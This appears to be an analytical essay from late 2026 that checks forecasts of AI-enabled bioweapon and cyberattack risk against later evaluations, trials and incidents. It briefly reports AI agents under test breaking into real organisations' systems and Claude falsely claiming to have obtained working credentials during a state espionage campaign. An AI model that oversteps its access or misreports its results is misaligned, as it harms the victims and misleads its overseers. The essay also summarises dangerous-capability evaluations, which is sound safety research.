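The institute ran the survey between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. Participants considered thirteen capabilities that a language model might gain, and estimated when each would arrive and how likely a deadly human-caused epidemic would then be. One capability was matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments, and another was doing well on long written questions about creating biological threats.

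Forecasting a date in the 2030s was reasonable given the evidence at the time. The two trials of early 2024 had found no significant effect, and OpenAI had just kept o1's risk rating at Medium. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review published as the survey began, described the existing research as early-stage, often speculative, or limited in its methods and transparency.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* says the specialists included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Of the 46 specialists, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The generalists had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

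*There is minimal quality data on expert concern*, a forum post, points out that only 3% of the roughly 1,500 experts the institute invited completed the survey, which the institute had warned would take 5 to 15 hours. People willing to spend that long on AI and bioweapons probably worry about the subject more than their colleagues do, so their estimates of risk may be higher than the field's. Their greater concern is less likely to explain the late dates they predicted, because people who worry about AI usually expect it to improve sooner than others do.

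### The Virology Capabilities Test and o3

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with virologists, who wrote and reviewed the questions. Cai explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that each question describes a problem in a virology laboratory and asks which factors matter and what to change. The model answers once, with no follow-up. The test covers practical knowledge that could be misused but leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

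SecureBio first compared models with individual virologists answering questions in their own narrow areas. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, matched the median virologist, so a model that was already public when the survey began could meet the easier standard.

Even experts scored only 21.1% on the questions that don't need images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a newer model. A model can therefore beat the average virologist and still get most of the questions wrong.

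The survey asked about a higher standard, the best of five teams of virologists. A team can combine its members' knowledge and catch some of their mistakes, so it should beat most of them working alone. When the participants made their forecasts, nobody had measured how well such teams would do. The participants associated models reaching this standard with a large increase in risk, so Williams and colleagues set out to find out whether models had already reached it. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $37,000 for a study of how expert groups performed (*SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, 2025).

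OpenAI's o3 matched the top team. The median respondent had expected this to happen only after 2030, at least five years later than it did.

### Whether the comparison was fair

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a memo on the study, labels its chart as showing when AI would "outperform" the top team, but its text says that o3 can "match" one, which would not count as outperforming. This is a small problem, because models were improving quickly and were unlikely to take another five years to move from a tie to a narrow win.

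A more serious complication is that the participants had to forecast the virologists' score as well as the model's. Suppose they expected the best team to get 70% of the questions right, and it got 40%. A model could then match the team years before the predicted date, even if the participants had predicted the pace of AI progress exactly. Some of the error may therefore have come from overestimating virologists. Participants also had less information about existing scores than later readers did, because SecureBio published its paper on the test only in April 2025, after the survey had closed.

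With five teams, the standard also depended on which teams took part. A sixth team might have outscored the others, and o3 would then have fallen short.

The participants were forecasting a score on this test, and they got it wrong. Troubleshooting on paper is easier than working in a laboratory, but that matters only for what someone concludes about danger from the score. It doesn't make the comparison unfair.

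The institute carefully checked one of its thirteen scenarios and thought that models had probably met a second, the one about long written questions. The biologists' assessment of o1's long answers in December 2024 also supported this. Both scenarios involved written answers, the kind of task at which language models were improving fastest. The results are good evidence that the participants underestimated progress on tests, but they don't show that the dates for the other scenarios were also too late.

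### From a test score to a risk

Participants also estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The table gives the median expert's answers.

| Assumption | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, but developers prevent jailbreaking and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

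Oddly, the estimated annual risk was slightly higher if AI scored well on a written test (1.5%) than if half of non-experts could make a dangerous virus (1.25%). With so few respondents, the difference may be noise. Some respondents may also have taken the test score as a sign that AI had become much more capable in general. Even with the most alarming ability in the table, the estimated annual risk stayed below 2%, presumably because most people who could make a virus would never want to.

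TIME reported that recent developments in AI could mean human-caused pandemics were five times more likely than a year earlier. The figure comes from dividing 1.5% by 0.3%, because o3 had met the condition for the 1.5% estimate. But the experts gave that estimate when most of them thought such a model was more than five years away. They might have imagined a system much more useful than o3. After learning that o3 had already met the condition, they could reasonably have decided that the test was less informative than they had assumed.

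A later survey gives some reason to think so. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe how the institute began the survey after Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, contacted it in August 2025, several months after o3's result. The 77 participants gave a median probability of 0.3% for an outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median was still 0.3% even though this event was slightly broader than the one in the earlier survey. The participants were a different group, and some may not have heard about o3. Still, if the earlier conditional estimates had predicted well what informed people would believe once the condition was met, the median should have been closer to 1.5%.

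*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models attacks in which individuals or very small groups engineer a virus. Righetti multiplied estimates of how many people could do it, how many would try, how often they would succeed and how often an attack would start an epidemic. His estimate of the risk of such an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0% a year if AI crossed two thresholds. The first is that a randomised trial shows AI enabling an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. The second is that AI helps people write attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory.

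Eleven reviewers gave lower medians, which rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, a similar relative increase. Righetti's 90% range for his higher figure, 1.0%, ran from 0.15% to 13%, so that estimate is imprecise. He also co-wrote the institute's survey and drew on forecasting data for his own report, so the two studies are not independent evidence for a fivefold or sevenfold increase.

His report shows why a written test is not enough. Its first threshold requires a measured improvement in what people can do, which is much closer than a test score to the event that would increase the risk.

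### What Anthropic and OpenAI decided

Developers strengthened their safeguards before anyone had measured such an improvement. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company started preparing in advance. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the protections, but Anthropic thought its upcoming models faced "an increasing risk of meeting this threshold".

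In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had applied them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* calls the release "a precautionary and provisional action" and says that the company had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require the protections". Anthropic could no longer show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

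Under ASL-2, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and defended their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 also required defences against sophisticated non-state attackers.

The distinction confused some readers. One commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical forum post, asked how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had. The difference had no practical effect on users, but it matters a lot when judging a forecast. Amodei had suggested that Anthropic might reach ASL-3 in 2025. Anthropic did apply the ASL-3 safeguards that year, but it had not established that the model had the corresponding capability.

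OpenAI was using similar language by then, warning in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", a statement that Righetti quotes. That July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. This too was precautionary. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model met its threshold of being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

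Both companies therefore acted more than four years before most experts expected the capabilities to arrive. But the companies were judging when they could no longer rule out a danger, so the gap doesn't measure how far they disagreed with the experts. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, a forum post from 2025, made a bolder forecast, with a median date of late 2025 for AI that could support novices in acquiring and using biological weapons.

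In 2026 Anthropic replaced the single ASL-3 question with two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, the second of which concerns novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This was a stronger claim than it had made about Opus 4, but it was about groups with money and skills, whereas the 2024 wording of ASL-3 was about people with a basic technical background. Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2.

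### The laboratory trial

The best evidence about such people comes from a randomised trial that Active Site ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest public trial of its kind. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Active Site assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

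Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a short course on using language models, but no instruction in the biology. They attempted five tasks representing stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Staff assessed the results without knowing who had used AI.

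The group with language models could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. These included o3, which had matched the top team of virologists, and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under ASL-3. GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial.

| Measure | With language models | Internet only | p-value |
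|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed the cell-culture task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

On the main measure, the models made no detectable difference. Cell culture, one of the core tasks, gave the most support to those who expected uplift, and participants with a model finished it about six days sooner. The significant difference in the last row excludes people who dropped out, which can make the groups less comparable, although almost equal numbers dropped out of each (13 and 12). It was also one of many comparisons, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the trial's main finding.

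Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose after the trial. They estimated that a person with language models was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as someone without them. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which means the model gives a 95% probability that the true value is in that range. There was about an 86% probability that language models helped, but the effect could have been anywhere from a moderate hindrance to a large help.

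For the core sequence, the same model estimated a ratio of 1.32, although the raw results give 0.79. The model's figure is higher because it estimates each task's ratio partly from results on the other tasks, and participants with AI did better on four of the five. This is sensible when only nine people finished the whole sequence, but the estimate then depends on how similar the tasks are.

Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, people in the group with AI were more likely to get that far than people in the group without it. Language models seem to have helped people start and make progress, but they don't seem to have helped more people finish within eight weeks. Someone with more time might eventually have succeeded.

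#### How much uplift the trial could rule out

Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were much lower, which made the trial far less informative. The trial would probably have missed a true doubling of the internet group's 6.6% success rate. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a rise to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%.

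The result is still evidence against the 10-point increase in Righetti's threshold, at least for these novices and models. A standard 95% interval for the difference between the groups, calculated from the nine successes, runs from about 10 percentage points fewer successes with AI to 7 points more. The study didn't test the threshold directly, because Righetti specified graduates making a virus as complex as influenza, and Active Site's tasks were only a simplified substitute for that.

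Participants with AI became less convinced over time that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model. The models often recommended the wrong materials, which a novice may not notice. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, which suggests that asking more questions would not have been enough to improve results.

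The trial was easier than a real project in that Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did not have to combine the tasks into a complete project, but harder in that they could work only during the sessions and could not ask anyone for help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because later models, specialised biology tools and more practised users could all lead to better results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

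The result counts against the idea that novices using o3 could already reach a level of skill comparable to its virology score. It doesn't show that Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong to take precautions, because they had to decide before the trial was complete and neither had claimed to have proof of uplift.

### What forecasters had predicted for the trial

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The table shows the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks.

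| Forecast | Internet only | With language models | Second rate divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 participants | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Every group overestimated how well novices would do, and the virologists' forecast for people with AI was nearly eight times the actual rate. Superforecasters came closest, but their forecast for people with AI was still about three times the actual rate. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 13%, so chance is unlikely to explain even the superforecasters' error.

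Virologists presumably know better than anyone how difficult the work is. They may have made these forecasts because they have forgotten how hard it was to learn, or because they mostly teach motivated students who can ask for help. But their median forecast is imprecise because it comes from only 17 virologists. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time, which suggests but does not prove that the groups differ.

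The ranking also depends on which prediction is scored. Superforecasters were best at predicting how many people would succeed. But the virologists' medians implied that AI would increase the success rate by about a third, and the superforecasters' that it would double. Hong and colleagues' combined estimate for a typical task is a 42% increase, which is closer to the virologists' figure. The virologists may have misjudged novices' abilities more than the effect of AI.

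These errors were the opposite of those in the earlier survey. In the winter of 2024–25, participants expected AI to take longer than it did to match a team of virologists on a written test. A few months later, a partly similar mix of experts and superforecasters expected AI to help novices in a laboratory more than it did. Moving experts' forecasts earlier or later by a fixed number of years would not have corrected both errors.

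Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change makes sense, because the trial tested only one of the barriers to an attack and most forecasters had not thought an outbreak likely.

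They would have raised their estimates if the effect had been larger. When asked to imagine a repeat in 2026 in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they gave a median risk of 0.7%. The median rose to 1.3% for a scenario in which half of the participants succeeded at the core tasks.

They did not expect either result soon. Their median forecast for novices with AI was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if it did so in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. That agreement is remarkably close, given that most of the same people had predicted the first trial badly. In a group of 77, one more success would raise the rate by 1.3 percentage points, almost the width of that range.

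## Cyber assessments from 2023 and what systems later did

Cyber capability is easier to measure than biological capability because a language model connected to a computer can carry out much of a cyberattack on its own, and a tester can quickly check whether it succeeded. In Active Site's laboratory, people had to do the biological work themselves, and most failed with or without a chatbot. Researchers measured cyber capability often between 2024 and 2026. Most of the estimates that included dates came from British government analysts, who gave probabilities in words and didn't name a test that would show whether they were right.

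### Estimates from 2023

In October 2023 the UK government judged that generative AI was unlikely (25–35%) to fully automate computer hacking by 2025. It expected AI to make break-ins faster and more numerous, mainly through tailored phishing messages and copied malware. It thought experiments in using AI to find new flaws and evade detection were much less mature.

The government didn't define "fully automate". Computer worms have spread without human help since the 1980s, so the phrase must have meant something more, perhaps a system that chooses its own way into a network and adapts when something goes wrong.

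Two months later, a study from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, gave no date. In *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, which drew on interviews with more than 50 experts, Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023) expected AI to help less technical people try unfamiliar kinds of attack and improve them step by step. They were less certain that it would produce wholly new kinds of attack, which they considered the most serious long-term concern.

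Janjeva and colleagues also argued that unreliable models are more useful to attackers than to defenders. An attacker loses very little if a model writes malware that doesn't work, but a similar mistake in a defensive system could let someone in. This argument is most convincing for low-effort attacks on many targets. A spy who has spent months getting into one network has more to lose, because any mistake might reveal the operation.

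The institute's security centre, CETaS, returned to the subject in 2024 and still gave no firm date. It wrote in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* that AI could profoundly disrupt the field "over a longer time horizon".

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had made a bolder forecast on 7 June 2023 in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* He thought the language model he expected to exist in 2030 would probably be better than humans at hacking.

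Steinhardt expected hacking ability to rise with general programming ability, which was improving quickly. He also pointed out that it is easy to check whether an exploit works, so a model can practise on open-source software on its developer's own computers and become very good before it is used on anyone else's. Biology has no equivalent, since each attempt can take days of laboratory work.

He estimated that the model would work five times as fast as a person, and that its developer could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human work in 2.4 months. He expected its main limit to be autonomy, and guessed that it would do several days' worth of human work before someone had to reset or redirect it. One commenter replied that a model able to work reliably for a day on many kinds of tasks would soon learn to continue for weeks or longer.

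At least one of the forecasts Steinhardt relied on was too cautious. He cited a Metaculus median of 2028 for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

### The NCSC's assessment of January 2024

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, published a more detailed assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, on 24 January 2024. It covers the following two years and draws on classified intelligence as well as public sources. The NCSC estimated how much AI would help three kinds of attacker at each stage of an attack. In the table, lateral movement means spreading from one computer to others inside a network, and exfiltration means copying data out of it.

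| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, criminals and activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Tools (malware, exploits) | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
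| Lateral movement | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

On the NCSC's scale, plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift". In one cell, the NCSC gave a probability (about 40% to just under 50%) instead of the size of the uplift.

The larger gains are mostly at stages that involve reading and writing. A language model can write a phishing message without the spelling mistakes that often reveal one, and can summarise stolen files to show which are valuable. The NCSC expected much less help with moving inside someone else's network, which requires more technical skill.

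The text and the table don't fully agree. In the text, the NCSC thought it highly likely that any limited uplift in developing malware and exploits would go only to attackers who were already capable. In the table, the least skilled group gains more from AI-assisted tools than organised crime does. Perhaps the NCSC was thinking of novices using tools that other people had built, but it didn't explain the difference.

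On sophisticated operations, the NCSC wrote, "More advanced uses are unlikely to be realised before 2025." Read literally, this implied a roughly one in three chance that such uses would appear within just over eleven months, which is high for so short a period.

The NCSC's reasoning was mostly about training data. It thought AI could generate malware that evaded security filters only if someone trained it on good examples of exploits, and it saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had enough of them. It therefore expected sophisticated use to stay limited to groups with good data, money, and expertise in both AI and hacking. The argument is weaker if attackers can use someone else's general-purpose model, which may have learned enough from ordinary code to generate such malware.

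The NCSC also made its whole assessment conditional on "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the period, and warned that one could change the outlook for malware and zero-day exploits. But its glossary sets a demanding standard, defining transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society. The reasoning models that OpenAI released in September 2024 were an important technical advance, but they hadn't transformed society by the end of the year, so the NCSC could not reasonably have used the condition to excuse a wrong forecast for 2024.

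### Tests of AI agents in 2024

By April 2024, researchers had evidence that models could do some of the technical work. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested agents (language models that can use software tools and act over many steps) on 15 publicly known security flaws. An agent running GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) when given each flaw's public description, but only one (7%) without the descriptions. The other models tested exploited none.

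The difference between 87% and 7% suggests that finding a flaw was much harder for GPT-4 than exploiting one that had already been described. The sample was small, so the true success rate with descriptions could plausibly have been from 60% to 98%.

Researchers at Stanford released a harder test, Cybench, in August 2024. They took 40 tasks from four hacking competitions and recorded how long the fastest human team had needed for each. The best model in their first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%) without hints. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes, and the hardest task had taken almost 25 hours.

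In November, Google reported that its agent Big Sleep had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database program. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. Google believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding a flaw of that kind in widely used software. However, it thought a conventional testing tool designed for the same target would probably have done at least as well.

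None of these results contradicted the NCSC's judgement about 2024, which was about attackers. Google also had the money and expertise that the NCSC considered necessary. But the results showed that general-purpose models could do technical work without special training on exploits. This fits what Anthropic said that October about its own models' offensive abilities.

### The NCSC's assessment of May 2025

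The NCSC revised its assessment on 7 May 2025 in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. Tech Monitor reported that a government minister, Pat McFadden, presented the new version as a declassified intelligence assessment. The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | January 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI matters most | Social engineering | Finding flaws and developing exploits (highly likely) |
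| Who benefits from advanced uses | Groups with good data, expertise and resources | In the near term, only highly capable states get the full benefit |
| Advanced attacks | More advanced uses unlikely before 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 |
| Unexpected progress | Assumes no significant breakthrough | "Technical surprise is likely" |

The most important change is in the first row. In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to give at most modest help with exploits. It later judged that AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027, and that it was highly likely to help skilled groups find and exploit unknown ones. It added that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack had already shrunk to days.

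The government's 2023 assessment and the NCSC's 2025 one both used "unlikely" for full automation, but the first was about hacking in general and the second was about advanced attacks, which are harder to automate. The second also covered a longer period, about 32 months to the end of its final year rather than 26. The NCSC probably wasn't expressing much more concern by giving a harder task a similar probability over a somewhat longer period, but the wording is too loose to be sure.

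The NCSC was less careful in its next sentence, where it wrote that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop" without giving a probability. A reader could easily take this as a prediction that full automation wouldn't happen, although the NCSC had just given it a roughly one-in-three chance. Such a firm statement is also hard to reconcile with the warning that a technical surprise was likely.

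### AISI's tests and the 32-step range

The best long-running series of tests comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has evaluated more than 30 leading AI systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, which need less than a year of experience. The best models in the report averaged 50% on these tasks. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience.

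AISI also estimated how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that models completed with a 50% success rate. That time rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour in mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. AISI called eight months an upper bound, so the doubling time may have been shorter.

Other results in the report suggest that these scores were an imperfect measure of how models would perform in real attacks. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one model and raised its success rate by nearly ten percentage points without changing the model. An attacker who put in the same effort might get better results than the standard tests showed. But models still did badly on a cyber range, a practice network where an attack requires several successful stages. They were getting better at the easiest of the first three stages, but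 rarely managed the second or third.

AISI had built another range, a 32-step simulation of an attack on a company's network. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the entire range in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, it reported 6 completions in 10 attempts.

As in a biology project with many steps, small gains in reliability at each step greatly raise the chance of finishing. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that succeeded at each one 90% of the time would finish them all in about one attempt in 29. Finishing 30% of the time would require a success rate of about 96% per step, and finishing 60% of the time would require about 98%.

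The difference between April and May is weak evidence of further improvement, because with only ten attempts in each month, a gap that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The first complete runs are more important, but nobody was defending the range, and a real company's security staff might have noticed the intruder well before the last step.

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* used data from the non-profit METR to estimate that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, task length grows about sevenfold in a year, compared with about 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight months. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because METR's tasks are mostly about software and the faster rate is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. But AISI also found that the newest models were above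 the earlier trend on its own cyber tasks.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described how attackers had used the company's model Claude in a real operation. Anthropic had detected the campaign that September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people intervened at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign.

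Outside security researchers had doubts about Anthropic's account. Anthropic didn't publish the technical evidence that other companies would need to check it or look for the same attackers, and the group relied largely on ordinary, publicly available hacking tools. Anthropic also stood to gain from describing its product as powerful and its staff as able to stop misuse, although admitting that spies had used Claude was not good publicity.

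The estimate of 80–90% is also hard to interpret. Suppose an operation involves 1,000 small actions, and a person does only five of them, deciding whom to attack and when to go further. The AI has done 99.5% of the actions, but the operation might still fail without the person. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so someone had to check its results. Anthropic described this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

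Anthropic's account is therefore good evidence that attackers had a model do much of the routine work, but much weaker evidence that they no longer needed skilled people.

Other misuse was more common. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (about 67%) had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. The figures include only accounts that Anthropic caught, and they don't show how many of the tools worked or were new.

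### OpenAI's ratings and the incidents of 2026

OpenAI first treated a model launch as High in cyber operations on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* describes this as a precaution. In August the company said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical. By 1 September, about seven months after the first High launch, OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical, and *Path to Astra* names it as the company's first model at that level.

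A model can meet the 2025 definition of Critical by devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given a general goal. This is very close to the fully automated advanced attack that the NCSC had called unlikely up to 2027. OpenAI applied its own definition to its own product, so its decision isn't independent confirmation. But the rating led OpenAI to restrict access to Astra's full cyber abilities, so the announcement is less likely to have been just advertising.

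In several incidents in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into the computer systems of real organisations. The UK government has since committed £40 million to a unit that will monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*.

### Which judgements held

| Judgement | Result by November 2026 |
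|---|---|
| Generative AI is unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025 (October 2023) | Held |
| More advanced uses are unlikely before 2025 (January 2024) | Held, on public evidence |
| AI gives minimal or no uplift in lateral movement over two years (January 2024) | Probably failed for at least one capable group |
| Sophisticated use stays with groups that have good data and expertise in AI (January 2024) | Partly failed |
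| AI almost certainly increases the volume and impact of attacks over two years (January 2024) | Too vague to tell |
| Finding and exploiting flaws becomes the most significant use (May 2025) | Held so far |
| Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 (May 2025) | In serious doubt for capability; open for actual attacks |

The 2023 judgement held even if "by 2025" meant the end of that year, because people still chose the targets and made the main decisions in the most automated campaign publicly reported by then. The judgement about advanced uses before 2025 is less certain, because a state that had used AI in a sophisticated operation would have had good reason to hide it.

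The NCSC's estimate for lateral movement seems to have been too low. Anthropic reported that in September 2025, within the two years the estimate covered, Claude moved through victims' networks with little direction. If Anthropic exaggerated Claude's role, the estimate could still be right, and the weak results on AISI's first range give that view some support.

The same campaign undermines the NCSC's argument about data. The attackers were probably well funded and skilled, as the NCSC expected, but they used a commercial model, so they didn't need their own collection of exploits or the expertise to train an AI system. The NCSC had partly anticipated this in 2024, when it saw a realistic possibility that such advantages would matter less over time. By May 2025 it thought most groups would almost certainly use or adapt existing models.

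The NCSC's own figures don't show a steady rise in the volume and impact of attacks. It counted 89 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives 80 for the year to August 2026, out of 1,831 reports. These figures cover only incidents that organisations reported to the NCSC, and a single year can be unusual. AI might still have made attacks more common, but no one can observe how many would have happened without AI.

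The NCSC's broader claim that attackers would mostly improve existing techniques fits the evidence better. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. But this statistic doesn't measure how much AI was involved. If an AI system found an unknown flaw in a company's website and used it to break in, the incident would still count as exploitation of a public-facing application, which is one of the four categories.

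Whether the judgement about full automation was right depends on what the NCSC meant by "development". If it meant that fully automated attacks would become technically possible, OpenAI's rating and the complete runs of AISI's range suggest that they had, or nearly had, within 16 months. The 2026 incidents also make it harder to defend the unqualified statement that skilled people would have to stay in the loop. If the NCSC meant that criminals or states would carry out such attacks, there was no well-documented public case by November 2026, and the forecast period had more than a year left.

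Steinhardt's forecast is for 2030, but his reasoning has held up well. Models improved at hacking as they improved at programming, and could complete long attacks years before 2030. His guess about autonomy is harder to check, because AISI's cyber range doesn't show how long a model could keep working in a network where people were trying to stop it.

### The new projections to 2028

The NCSC published another assessment with its annual review on 3 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that the NCSC now considers AI-powered malware highly likely (about 80–90%) to hit Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. The NCSC expects this to be ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until they pay. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a trade association's summary, says only that such malware "will likely be used".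 On the yardstick, "likely" means 55–75%, so the summary understates the NCSC's confidence.

In 2025 the NCSC saw only a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences failed to keep up. The new forecast is of an actual attack. The two forecasts cover different events and years, but the NCSC seems to have become considerably more worried.

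The NCSC kept some of its earlier views. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the danger came from old weaknesses that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale, and denied that AI had created new ways to attack. Janjeva and colleagues had expected something similar in 2023.

Defenders can use the same ability. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* promotes work with the NCSC on using AI to strengthen systems and detect threats, and techUK reports that a government pilot used AI to find hundreds of potential flaws in official software. But someone still has to install the fixes, which is difficult for critical services running on old equipment. In a lecture earlier in 2026, Horne warned that attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in such equipment on a large scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

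The ransomware forecast will be easier to check than the NCSC's earlier claims about volume and impact, because it specifies a type of attack, a target and a year. However, the term "AI-powered malware" is ambiguous. If it includes any malicious program written with a chatbot's help, the forecast may come true without anyone noticing, since investigators often can't tell how a program was written. Investigators are more likely to find evidence if the term covers only malware that uses an AI model during the attack, but such an event is also less probable.

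## What drove the revisions

In May 2025, the NCSC named finding and exploiting flaws as the main use of AI for attackers. Researchers had already published tests in which AI agents did both. Most of the earlier revisions are harder to trace to a cause. Between the AI Impacts surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023, companies released ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bing's chatbot, Google's Bard and the first two Claude models. Prominent people also signed two public letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. Any of these events could have helped move the surveyed researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from 2060 to 2047.

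The candidate causes do predict somewhat different patterns.

| Cause | When revisions would come | Reasons forecasters would give |
|---|---|---|
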